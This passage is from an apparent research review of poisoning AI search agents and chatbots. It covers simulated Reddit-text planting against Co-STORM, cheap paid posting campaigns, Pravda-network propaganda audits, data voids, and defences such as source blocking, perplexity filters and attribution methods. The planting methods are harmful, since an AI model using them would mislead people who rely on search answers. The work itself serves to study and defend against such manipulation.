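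Zhang and colleagues compare these rates with the snippet test that altered one page, and conclude that the extra text dilutes the attack only modestly. The snippet test that altered three pages is a fairer comparison. Its conditional rates were 9 to 12 points higher, with about a tenth as many planted words per page. Overall mention rates fell further, from between 33% and 46% with snippets to between 18% and 31% with full threads. Most of Co-STORM's drop came from lower exposure, which went from 66.1% to 35.7%. (The abstract describes the full-page result as poisoning an entire subreddit and calls the rates citation rates, but the table reports conditional mentions with three altered threads.)

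Even in this test, the planted words can make up a larger share of the text the model reads than of the text the searches return. Co-STORM cuts the text it gives the model to 1,000 words per turn of its discussion. If all 130 planted words remained, they would be 13% of that turn's text, compared with 0.6% of what the searches returned. A planted passage also needs to enter the agent's notes only once to be available for the final report.

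### A test on supplements

In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts on peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said companies were using the forum to influence AI search, Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. Zhang and colleagues then ran another simulation to estimate how much harm this practice could do.

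Co-STORM received 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts about compounds with little good evidence behind them. The planted text promoted a compound that does not exist. Co-STORM retrieved the planted text for 99 questions (21.5%) and named the compound in 46 of those reports. That is 46.5% of the reports where it retrieved the text, and 10% of all reports.

The conditional rate is close to Co-STORM's 50.6% in the main test, but exposure was about a third as high. The team attributes the lower rates to the greater variety of the questions. The 10% figure may therefore be a better guide to what happens when many people ask different questions, although searches based on questions from Reddit could be unusually likely to return Reddit pages. The count includes every report that named the compound, including some that mentioned it only in passing.

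### From the simulation to the live web

The simulation skips two steps that a real attack would depend on: the planted comment would have to survive the site's moderators, and the search engine would have to index it. In the snippet setting, the search engine would also have to choose the planted words for its excerpt, whereas the program always put them there. If, for illustration, half of planted comments survived and a quarter of the survivors appeared in the snippet, Co-STORM's 31% would fall to about 4%.

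The team did not measure any of these steps. Moderation varies a lot, and Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which one editor's hundreds of invented articles on Russian history stayed on Chinese Wikipedia for over a decade.

The rates were probably higher than for ordinary questions because the team looked for topics on which people rely on forums and someone could profit from manipulation. The fictional items could have raised or lowered the rates. A model has no stored knowledge that contradicts a claim about an invented restaurant, but it also has no other source to support it.

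GPT-4o-mini is much weaker than current models, and a stronger one might detect that only one anonymous comment recommends a product. But newer models are still sensitive to wording, and they rank the same text differently. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models six descriptions of the same fictional product. GPT-6, Gemini 3.6 and Grok each ranked one kind of rewritten text first for 66% to 76% of brands, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 usually ranked it last. The experiment gave the pages directly to the models, so it did not measure how often search agents would find them.

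For commercial agents, the study only counted which pages they cited for the same 176 questions, because the team could not intercept their searches and considered it unethical to plant text on the live web. The study therefore did not show what 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reported, that a 13-word snippet is often enough to manipulate the agents behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search.

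Gemini Deep Research cited user-generated content in 623 of 5,157 citations (12.1%), and 102 of those pages recurred within a topic. OpenAI Deep Research cited it in 3 of 748 (0.4%). Gemini's agent therefore meets at least the precondition for this kind of poisoning. OpenAI's agent may be much less exposed, though an agent can also read pages it does not cite.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested deployed products by publishing harmless posts on public sites. Within seven days, eight of 10 AI search platforms cited a concept the team had made up. An invented concept is close to the best case for someone planting content, because no other pages explain it. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that posts on other subjects mostly failed to appear. Publishing more posts did not always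 help either, as 40 posts on the team's self-hosted blog went uncited for a week.

Liu and colleagues also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote a fabricated research topic. The firm produced 13 public posts, and one AI search platform cited a post within an hour. The researchers made only one such purchase, and they do not claim that anyone can reliably steer arbitrary answers or recommendations this way.

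A single post can also mislead a search engine even if nobody planted it for that purpose. On the day of a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues searched for who had won, and Google's AI Overview named Paul before the fight took place. It cited several sources, but only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account said Paul had won. The other sources presumably could not contradict the post because there was no result to report yet.

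### What AI search engines cite

Audits of the sources cited in AI answers give some idea of how much of that material outsiders could alter. The results depend on the product and the questions asked.

Citations are fairly concentrated on a few websites. Liu and colleagues examined 17,211 citations from 10 platforms and found that the 20 most cited domains accounted for 20.5% to 70.8% of citations, depending on the platform. They also tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing sites linked to frequently cited domains, and found that 15 had low or medium barriers to both.

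In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The 25 most cited domains received 23.8% of all citations, while 59.1% of domains received only one citation. Government sites accounted for a third of the citations to those 25. Social media, including Reddit and YouTube, accounted for 8.8% of them, or about 2% of all citations.

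Most audits count cited domains rather than individual pages, so they can't show whether the pattern in the Cornell study holds for commercial search engines. Reddit could be among the most cited domains even if every answer cited a different thread, and then altering one thread would affect few answers.

Wikipedia is prominent in several audits, but AI search may not depend on it more than ordinary search does. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) reports that Wikipedia appeared for 81% of queries in ordinary Google results, 49% in OpenAI's Search GPT and 28% in AI Overviews. In *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026), Wikipedia and Reddit were the second and third most cited domains, but official sites, news outlets and specialist sites together supplied 79% to 88% of each platform's citations.

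On political questions, companies' models differ widely in how often they cite low-barrier sources, where users or site owners can publish freely. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki, Noguchi, et al., 2026) collected 3,861 answers about the positions of American and Japanese parties. Low-barrier sources made up at most 0.1% of GPT-5's citations, but 12.9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's for American parties and 17.2% for Japanese ones. The deep-research agents from OpenAI and Google show a similar gap.

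The same audit found that answers about governing parties relied less on the parties' own websites than answers about opposition parties did. The Republican Party's own sites supplied 10.3% of GPT-5's citations in answers about the party, compared with 86.8% for the American opposition parties. Telling the model about the user's political views barely changed the kinds of sources it cited.

Few of the cited pages are forum posts, but some of the others may be machine-written. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran a detector on the cited pages whose text they could collect and classed about 16% as AI-generated, with rates of 7.3% for ChatGPT and 27.8% for Copilot. Machine-written text may be accurate, but these search engines evidently don't exclude it, so someone could generate pages in bulk without facing a reliable filter for AI-generated text.

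### Blocking sources and detecting planted text

The simplest defence is to stop the agent from reading user-generated content. Zhang and colleagues blocked Co-STORM from reading eight sites that host such content, which stops the attack as long as the planted text is on one of them. The agent did not run more searches to replace the missing pages, so it used fewer sources.

| Measure, average per report | All sources | User-generated sites blocked |
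|---|---|---|
| Web pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Words | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources | 0.604 | 0.585 |

According to the abstract, blocking degrades the reports, but measured quality fell by only 0.04 points. Another language model gave the scores, and the team argues that such scores mostly reflect how well a report is written, so they could fail to reflect the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible for a question such as how to reach a cable company's customer service, but the experiment provides little evidence that blocking does much harm to the reports. Blocking also would not stop planted text on editable sites that are not on the list.

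An operator could instead have a language model check each retrieved passage for signs of manipulation. The team estimated that checking user-generated passages would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls, and that checking every page would add 33% to 61%. It did not report how many planted passages the check would catch or how many honest recommendations it would throw out.

Filters that look for improbable (high-perplexity) text did poorly, as they had in closed databases. The team compared 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 ordinary ones of the same length. The planted snippets had lower perplexity than real people's comments, so such a filter would tend to remove the genuine comments first. Even with the filter reversed, the best of three methods would correctly identify the planted snippet in only 67.5% of pairs of one planted and one ordinary snippet, against 50% for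 guessing.

The last defence the team examined was checking the finished report. The team compared each report that named a fictional item with a clean report on the same question, and found that these pairs were more alike than clean reports on different questions within a topic. It concludes that filtering reports by similarity does not work. But two reports on the same question should be more alike anyway, so a better baseline would have been two clean reports on the same question. The conclusion is still probably right, because the planted text typically changes only a small part of a report, and an operator would not normally have a clean version to compare it with.

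## What studies of deployed assistants show about influence campaigns

In the forum simulations, the researchers planted the text themselves and knew exactly what each agent had read. Researchers who study real influence campaigns usually see only an assistant's answers and the sources it cites. Their estimates of how often assistants repeat Russian propaganda range from 5% to about 70% of answers, largely because the researchers ask different questions and count different things.

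### The Pravda network

Much of the dispute concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the network in February 2024 and named an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea as its administrator.

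Few people read the Moscow-based network's websites. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reports in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that one of the network's English-language sites averages 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. Yet the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimates that the network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. The website Pulse Z reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, later counted up to 23,000 articles a day.

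The Sunlight Project concluded that the network was probably aimed at AI models rather than human readers. It called the tactic LLM grooming, which means publishing material in bulk in the hope that language models will learn or retrieve it. Some propagandists do have this aim. John Mark Dougan, an American who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But the network's low readership is only weak evidence that it targets AI models, because an ineffective campaign aimed at people would also have few readers.

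### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. For each claim, one prompt asked about it neutrally, one assumed it was true and asked for details, and one tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. Fifty-six answers (12.4%) linked to Pravda stories that spread false claims.

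In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 13 yes-or-no questions on a single day in April 2025. They asked each chatbot every question in four sessions in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) confirmed a false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and four did both.

The wording of the questions probably explains part of the gap. NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, and six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Zelensky had not banned the app, which had never been available in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and none of the 32 answers cited Pravda.

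NewsGuard's headline rate combines all three kinds of prompt, so it doesn't show how much the leading and hostile ones contributed. An October 2025 study by ISD suggests they could matter a lot. ISD asked four chatbots 300 questions about the war in Ukraine, and 18% of answers cited sources it attributed to the Russian state. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek*, a summary of the study, reports a rate of just over 10% for neutral questions and almost a quarter for malicious ones.

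The two audits also scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim and added only a caveat urging caution. Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. Among the answers they scored as not supporting a claim, ten cited Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports" and ten cited it while calling the claim unverified. Counting all 20 as misinformation would raise their rate from 5% to about 10%. The effect of the scoring could be larger, because other answers may have hedged without citing Pravda. But it would have to be much larger to explain the whole gap.

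Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of failing to separate claims that chatbots repeated from claims that they flagged as disinformation. This is only partly fair, because under NewsGuard's published rules an answer that identifies the claim as misinformation counts as a debunking. The objection therefore applies only to answers with milder caveats. Their stronger criticism is that NewsGuard used obscure prompts and did not publish the full set, so other researchers can't check how typical the prompts were.

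Timing may have mattered too. Alyukov and colleagues took five of their questions from the NewsGuard report and asked them almost seven weeks after it came out. By then, a chatbot that searched the web could find a page explaining that the claims behind those questions were false.

Their sample is also smaller than it looks, because they put the same questions to each chatbot repeatedly. Repeating a question shows how consistent a chatbot is, but it is weak evidence of how the chatbot would answer a different question. All 34 Pravda citations came from five of the 52 combinations of 13 questions and four chatbots. For three of the questions, Copilot cited Pravda in all eight sessions.

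### Grooming or data voids

A data void is a topic on which few reliable sources exist, so whatever has been published dominates search results. Alyukov and colleagues think data voids, rather than successful grooming, explain most of the Pravda citations they found. Every citation came in response to a narrow question, such as one about alleged weapons laboratories in Armenia. Broad questions on topics that many news outlets had covered, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced none. Five of the ten narrow questions also produced none.

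They argue that if grooming worked, the citations would have appeared across all types of question. But the experiments on training data and on retrieval both suggest that planted claims succeed mainly where there is little competing content. A campaign could therefore fail on broad questions and still affect narrow ones. Someone also has to publish the false page that the search engine finds in a data void. The commentary site Riddle similarly argues that the data-void result is compatible with NewsGuard's.

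Alyukov and colleagues make a better argument about intent. The network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not other media have covered the subject, whereas a campaign designed to exploit data voids would presumably concentrate on obscure topics. Still, publishing millions of articles indiscriminately will fill many voids unintentionally. The researchers accept that they can't rule out deliberate targeting.

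Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Alyukov and colleagues treat grooming mainly as an attempt to get disinformation into training data, while NewsGuard also includes attempts to influence what chatbots find through search. Under NewsGuard's definition, a Pravda page that a chatbot retrieves because nothing better exists counts as successful grooming if the network published it for that purpose.

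NewsGuard attributes much of the network's success to search engine optimisation, which makes pages more visible in search results. It also warns that blocking the network would not solve the problem, because the same falsehoods would remain available from their original sources. This makes it harder to tell how much the Pravda sites themselves contribute. If a chatbot would have found the claim on a state news site anyway, the Pravda copy has almost no effect, and neither audit tested whether this was the case.

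### Citing, repeating and endorsing

An assistant can cite a propaganda site for a correct fact, repeat a false claim to rebut it, or endorse a false claim without citing anything. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, 21 answers confirmed a false claim. Gemini gave 14 of them, yet it never cited Pravda. Checking only the answers that cited Pravda would have missed 17 of the 21.

The distinction matters even more in three larger or newer studies. In one, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit that assesses websites for disinformation, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover.

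The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice and reported on 3,000 answers in *GEO for Geopolitics*. The United States and the European Union have both sanctioned the foundation, a fake human rights organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Russian paramilitary Wagner Group. Miller (2026) summarises the results in *AI Manipulation*.

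In the third and largest study, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) automatically generated 6,000 questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine. They put the questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers.

| Study | Questions | What the researchers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims, each asked three ways | Repeated the claim, with at most a mild caveat | 33.6% |
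| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 neutral questions, mostly narrow | Confirmed the claim | 5.0% |
| Miller | 50 claims from one sanctioned group | Endorsed the claim, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate view | 16.6% |
| GDI | Topics chosen as data voids | Repeated the claim, even if only to dispute it | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
| GDI | The same | Presented the claim as true | about 20% (Claude), 34% (Mistral) |
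| Greene and Shapiro | Questions based on Kremlin propaganda | Agreed with a Kremlin narrative | under 10% |

GDI's figure of about 70% covers 128 answers from each model. GDI reports that among the answers that repeated the claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60% and presented it as true in 28%. For Mistral, the shares were 20% and 48%. The table converts these into shares of all 128 answers to make comparison with the other studies easier. The models usually did not present the false or contested claim as fact, even on topics chosen because they lacked reliable coverage.

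GDI also found that answers could change a lot from one run to the next. It asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened. The answers fell into four categories, ranging from saying there was no evidence to stating flatly that Russia controlled the village. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. If GDI asked every question eight times, the 128 answers cover only 16 questions.

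*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 52% of answers in the Demos study rejected or debunked the claim in some way. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without warning that the source was sanctioned. Adding these to the 16.6% and saying that almost half of the answers served Russian propaganda would be misleading, because failing to mention sanctions is different from accepting a false claim. But 16.6% is still a poor result given how outlandish some of the claims were, such as the claim that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers' bodies into meat products.

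Demos tested models rather than the assistants most people use. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that the study had used GPT-4.1 Mini, which was available only to developers and has since been retired. Mistral likewise distinguished the raw model from its own ready-made agent. These objections limit what the study shows about assistants such as ChatGPT, but developers build their own products on models like these.

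Greene and Shapiro say that earlier studies overstated the problem mainly because they were too small. A small sample makes an estimate less precise, but it doesn't by itself push the estimate upward. A larger sample drawn only from data voids might well give the same 70%. Greene and Shapiro's study is more informative about ordinary use mainly because its questions are broader. Answers agreed with Kremlin narratives even less often when the questions did not come from propaganda themes, and more than half of the answers that gave the Kremlin's perspective also cast doubt on it.

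No single model did best on every measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with Kremlin positions.

### The same questions in Russian and Latvian

A study of Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election found much higher citation rates, which varied greatly with the language of the question. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), produced for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, analysed 18,263 answers to questions about the election in three languages. It recorded how often Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search service and Google's AI Overviews cited sources that hostile states own or influence.

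| Language of the question | Owned or influenced by a hostile state | Owned by a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |

The figures for state ownership alone come from *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), an article by Propastop, an Estonian blog that tracks propaganda. The wider category depends more on the researchers' judgement. It includes the most frequently cited source, bb.lv, a Russian-language Latvian news site that the researchers assessed as following Kremlin narratives. But the language gap is large by either measure, and answers in Russian cited hostile sources more often than answers in Latvian for 52 of the 54 questions.

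These are rates of citation. Most of the answers to factual questions that the researchers could check were accurate. Claude, for example, used material from Russia's Central Election Commission to describe how Latvian elections work. The assistants seldom told users what kind of source they were citing. Only 5.4% of answers that cited the most frequently used hostile state media identified the source as such.

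The Pravda network accounted for 1% of the hostile citations. Openly Russian sources, such as the foreign ministry and the state news agency Sputnik, were far more common. If this is typical, Pravda is a minor source of the Russian state material in AI answers, despite the attention it has received.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that hostile sources in Latvia appeared most often on well-documented topics, which data voids don't explain well. According to Propastop, these topics included history, language policy and minority rights, and the share of hostile sources reached as much as 80% on whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers. The problem may be specific to a language rather than a topic. Good sources on these subjects may be scarcer in Russian, or a search in Russian may rank Russian pages higher.

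The effect doesn't seem to apply to minority languages in general. During Sweden's 2026 election, hostile sources appeared in 20.9% of answers in Russian, but only 0.1% of those in Swedish and under 1% of those in Arabic and Somali. ISD's *Talking Points* reports only small differences between five languages, which did not include Russian. Spanish and Italian questions each led to Russian state-attributed sources in 12 of 60 results, compared with 9 of 60 for French and German.

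Hostile sources did not become more common before the Latvian election. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues take this as a sign that the assistants' retrieval practices mattered more than coordinated interference. This is weak evidence because a campaign that publishes at a steady rate all year would also produce no rise. The differences between assistants are stronger evidence. Gemini cited hostile sources in 57.5% of its Russian answers and OpenAI's service in 16.8%, although both answered the same questions over the same period. Shortly before the election, Claude almost stopped citing Sputnik Latvia and another state outlet, RIA Novosti, which looks like the result of a change to its search or filtering system.

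Gemini's 57.5% rate in the Latvian study and Greene and Shapiro's finding that it did not cite Kremlin domains can both be true. The Latvian study used a broad category of sources, and the 57.5% applies only to questions in Russian.

### Telling training from retrieval

NewsGuard describes both training data and search results as possible routes for propaganda, but its percentages don't separate the two. Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search, as it would in ordinary use, so their results don't separate them either. Miller attributes the Demos results to retrieval, and the citations support this for the answers that contain them. The Latvian study also measured citations, and Propastop notes that it did not fully investigate training data.

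A citation shows that the assistant found a page, but not that the page caused the claim. The model may have learned the claim in training, or accepted what the question assumed, and then found a page that agreed. An assistant may also have used web pages it didn't cite. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so researchers had to read the answers to identify its sources.

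A better test would ask the same questions with search switched on and off. Write B for the assistant asserting the false claim:

effect of search = P(B with search on) − P(B with search off)

The result could be negative, because a search also finds pages that debunk the claim. If the assistant still asserts the claim with search off, it may have learned it in training, but it may also be guessing or going along with the question. To check, researchers could ask about similar false claims that nobody has published. They could also compare two versions of a model, one trained before the claim appeared online and one trained after:

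effect of training ≈ P(B in the later model) − P(B in the earlier model), both with search off

This is only approximate because the two versions will also differ in other ways. Comparing many claims with different publication dates would help separate the effect of the new text from general changes in the model.

In a few cases, dates show that a chatbot's claims almost certainly came from search rather than training data. One chatbot in the NewsGuard audit cited a Pravda article from 20 February 2025, about two weeks before the report came out. In the GDI study, Claude quoted a report about Volnoye from 19 July 2026, and Mistral described the situation "as of August 2026". Developers are very unlikely to have trained and released new models in such a short time.

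GDI also tested the effect of excluding known propaganda sites from an assistant's searches. It gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude and compared 34 matched pairs of answers, with and without the list. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and for one answer with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. GDI considers the sample too small to show a difference. If a larger test also finds little difference, two possible explanations are that other sites carry the same claims, as NewsGuard warned, and that Claude tends to accept the claim in the question regardless of what it finds.

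The audits therefore give good evidence that propaganda reaches answers through search, but very little evidence about whether it also reaches them through training. The experiments on Chinese state media, which found that models had memorized phrases from scripted news, are much better evidence about training, but they concern a far larger and older body of text than the Pravda network's.

### Bulk publishing and small hoaxes

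The Pravda network's total output is a poor measure of how much text it takes to change a chatbot's answer. In NewsGuard's audit, the chatbots cited 92 different Pravda articles, about 0.003% of the 3.6 million the network published in 2024. Most of the others could not have been cited, because the audit covered only 15 claims. One chatbot cited three Pravda articles for the invented Truth Social ban, and nobody knows whether one article would have been enough to change its answer.

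Some of the falsehoods in the audit began as small fabrications. A Russian influence operation called Storm-1516 staged a video in which supposed Ukrainian soldiers burned an effigy of Trump. When NewsGuard asked whether this had happened, four of the ten chatbots said it had and cited Pravda articles. According to Lawfare, several chatbots also repeated invented stories about Ukrainian corruption that mentioned particular luxury properties. Few other pages would have connected Ukrainian officials with those properties, so the stories probably had little competition. In both cases, many sites had spread the story before anyone tested the chatbots, so the effect of the original can't be separated from that of the copies.

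The harmless posts by Liu and colleagues show more clearly what a few pages can do. Most of the AI search platforms they tested soon cited their made-up concept. But dozens of posts on the team's own blog went uncited for a week, so the posts' location seems to have mattered more than their number. A single satirical Facebook post misled Google's AI Overview about the boxing match.

Both subjects were almost perfect data voids, whereas influence campaigns are usually meant to change answers about wars, elections and governments, which thousands of other pages also cover. The low rates that Greene and Shapiro found for ordinary questions about Ukraine suggest that those other pages make the answers harder to change.

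Bulk publishing could still be useful to a campaign that can't predict what people will ask, because it produces at least one page on each of many narrow topics. It can also make a claim look better supported than it is. Miller reports that models cited the Foundation to Battle Injustice's material through 437 different links across a group of sites that reinforced each other. An assistant that finds the same claim on several sites may treat them as independent sources even though they all copied it from one.

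## Measuring how few texts an output depends on

Attribution estimates how much each training document or retrieved passage contributed to an output, so researchers learn more from it than from counting citations. They can also use it on ordinary answers, where nobody has planted anything, to see how many texts those answers depend on.

### Removing a document and retraining

The ideal test for training data is easy to describe. Train one model on the whole corpus and another on the same corpus without one document, then compare the probabilities they give to the answer:

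effect of the document = log P(answer, full corpus) − log P(answer, corpus without the document)

A leave-one-out effect of 0.1 means that the document makes the answer about 10% more probable. Measuring this effect takes one extra training run per document, which is impossible for a corpus of billions.

The test takes many training runs even for tiny corpora, because training is partly random. Two runs on identical data usually start from different random weights and process the data in a different order, so the resulting models give different answers. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test that removed 50 examples, one at a time, from a set of 1,024 text sequences. Averaging out the randomness took 50 repetitions, for a total of 2,550 training runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports that in an experiment with a small neural network, the outcomes looked much the same whichever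 example was missing. Predictions of the individual effects had almost no correlation with the results until the researchers averaged over many runs.

Removing many documents at once gives a clearer signal. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, retrained two small language models and a small image classifier on random subsets of their data. The typical ratio of output variance from randomness to output variance from the choice of data was 0.19 and 0.39 for the language models and 3.43 for the classifier, so randomness mattered more than the data only in the classifier. Retraining on random subsets is also the standard way to check attribution methods that need less computation. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between a method's predictions for the subsets and the retrained models' actual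 outputs.

The right answer also depends on the exact question. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, points out that data seen later has more influence. Asking what would happen if a developer reshuffled the data and retrained is therefore different from asking how much a document seen near the end of training influenced one particular model.

### Influence functions

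Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect from a single trained model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The formula predicts what adding one more copy of a document *z* would do to a quantity *f*, such as the log probability of an answer:

predicted change in *f* ≈ −(1/*N*) × ∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

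| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *N* | The number of documents in the training data |
| *θ* | The trained model's weights |
| *L*(*z*, *θ*) | The model's error on document *z* |
| ∇*L* and ∇*f* | Gradients, which are lists of how fast *L* or *f* changes as each weight increases |
| *H* | The Hessian, a grid of numbers describing how sharply the average training error curves as the weights change |
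| ᵀ | An instruction to multiply two lists number by number and add up the results |

Training on *z* pushes the weights in the direction −∇*L*, which reduces the error on *z*. Multiplying by *H*⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian, shrinks this push for weights that the rest of the data constrains tightly. Multiplying by ∇*f* then gives the resulting change in the answer's log probability. Suppose a model has a single weight, with ∇*L* = −2, *H* = 4, ∇*f* = 3 and *N* = 1,000. The predicted change in log probability is −(1/1,000) × 3 × (1/4) × (−2) = 0.0015, so another copy of the document would make the answer about 0.15% more probable. Removing a copy has the opposite predicted effect.

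For a model with 52 billion weights, *H* would have 52 billion rows and as many columns. Grosse and colleagues had to approximate it, partly by treating the model's layers as independent, and they left out the weights of the attention layers. The method also needs ∇*L* for every document it scores. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues estimate in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) that ranking all the pretraining data for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining. Both teams therefore scored only a sample of the data.

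The formula also assumes that training ended at a unique point of lowest error. Developers usually stop earlier, and many settings of the weights may fit the data about equally well. The usual remedy adds a penalty for moving far from the final weights. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the result describes small changes around the finished model and can match actual retraining poorly. They expect it to miss cases where a model reorganises itself during training.

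### How often the scores find the right documents

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the texts that influence functions score highest are related to the output. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models without the sentences relevant to a grammatical pattern or a fact. By comparing the models, they identified the cases where removing those sentences changed the output. Influence functions should have ranked the removed sentences near the top in these cases.

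For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the pattern. Results for facts were much worse: at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, in models trained on one corpus, and at most 26% in models trained on Wikipedia. With one of the three methods on Wikipedia, 66% mentioned only one part. These may not all be errors, since a model might learn from sentences about Paris alone that Paris is a likely answer to questions about capitals. But many of them would not help a developer find the source of a false claim.

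The sources of a fact are harder to find when many documents repeat it, which is a problem for detecting poisoning. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents taught the model each fact. When only one document contained a fact, the attribution method TRAK ranked that document first about 90% of the time. When 50 documents taught the same fact, fewer than 10% of them appeared in TRAK's top 50. The corresponding figures for another method, EK-FAC, were 70% and 45%.

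Part of the problem is that the evidence sits in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole document drowns it out. The standard error also gives little weight to tokens that the model has learned well. If the model gives the correct token probability *p*, then

gradient of −log *p* = (1 − *p*) × gradient of −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]

At *p* = 0.99, the factor 1 − *p* shrinks the token's contribution a hundredfold, even if the token carries the fact in question. Yu and colleagues dropped the factor and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. Several methods then found nearly all the right documents in one of the two tasks. The benefit partly carried over to an outside benchmark, where the team deleted the top-ranked documents and retrained. For EK-FAC, the resulting loss of accuracy was 30% with the old scores and 46% with the new ones, so the documents ranked highest by the new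 scores mattered more. Keyword search also did well on the invented facts, because they contained distinctive names.

*f-INE* (2025) tests attribution on text that researchers planted to make a model more negative about Joe Biden. Its method placed just over 60% of the planted examples in the top fifth of its ranking, compared with 44% for an older method and the 20% expected by chance. A developer who deleted that top fifth would lose a lot of clean data and still keep nearly 40% of the planted examples.

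Text matching is an alternative that takes less computation. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that searches all 3.2 billion of a model's training documents, rather than a sample, for passages that appear in the model's answer. But a matching document may have had no effect on the answer, especially if thousands of others contain the same phrase, and a false claim that the model has reworded may match nothing.

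### Removing passages from the context

Attribution is much easier for text in the context than for training data, because removing a passage requires no retraining. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes some of the text the model read and calculates how probable its original answer is without it. The paper distinguishes passages that cause a statement from passages that support it. If a model misreads a passage and makes a false statement, the passage caused the statement without supporting it.

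In an invented example, an assistant reads five passages and answers that a museum opened in 1931. With all five in its context, it gives that answer a probability of 0.90. The table shows the effect of removing one passage at a time. Each passage's score is the drop in the answer's log probability when that passage is removed.

| Passage removed | Probability of "1931" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, which gives the year as 1931 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
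| 2, which describes the opening without a year | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| 3, about ticket prices | 0.90 | 0 |
| 4, about the café | 0.90 | 0 |
| 5, which gives the year as 1934 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

Passage 1 accounts for 86% of the total positive score, 1.10 out of 1.28. Passage 5 has a negative score because it made the answer less likely.

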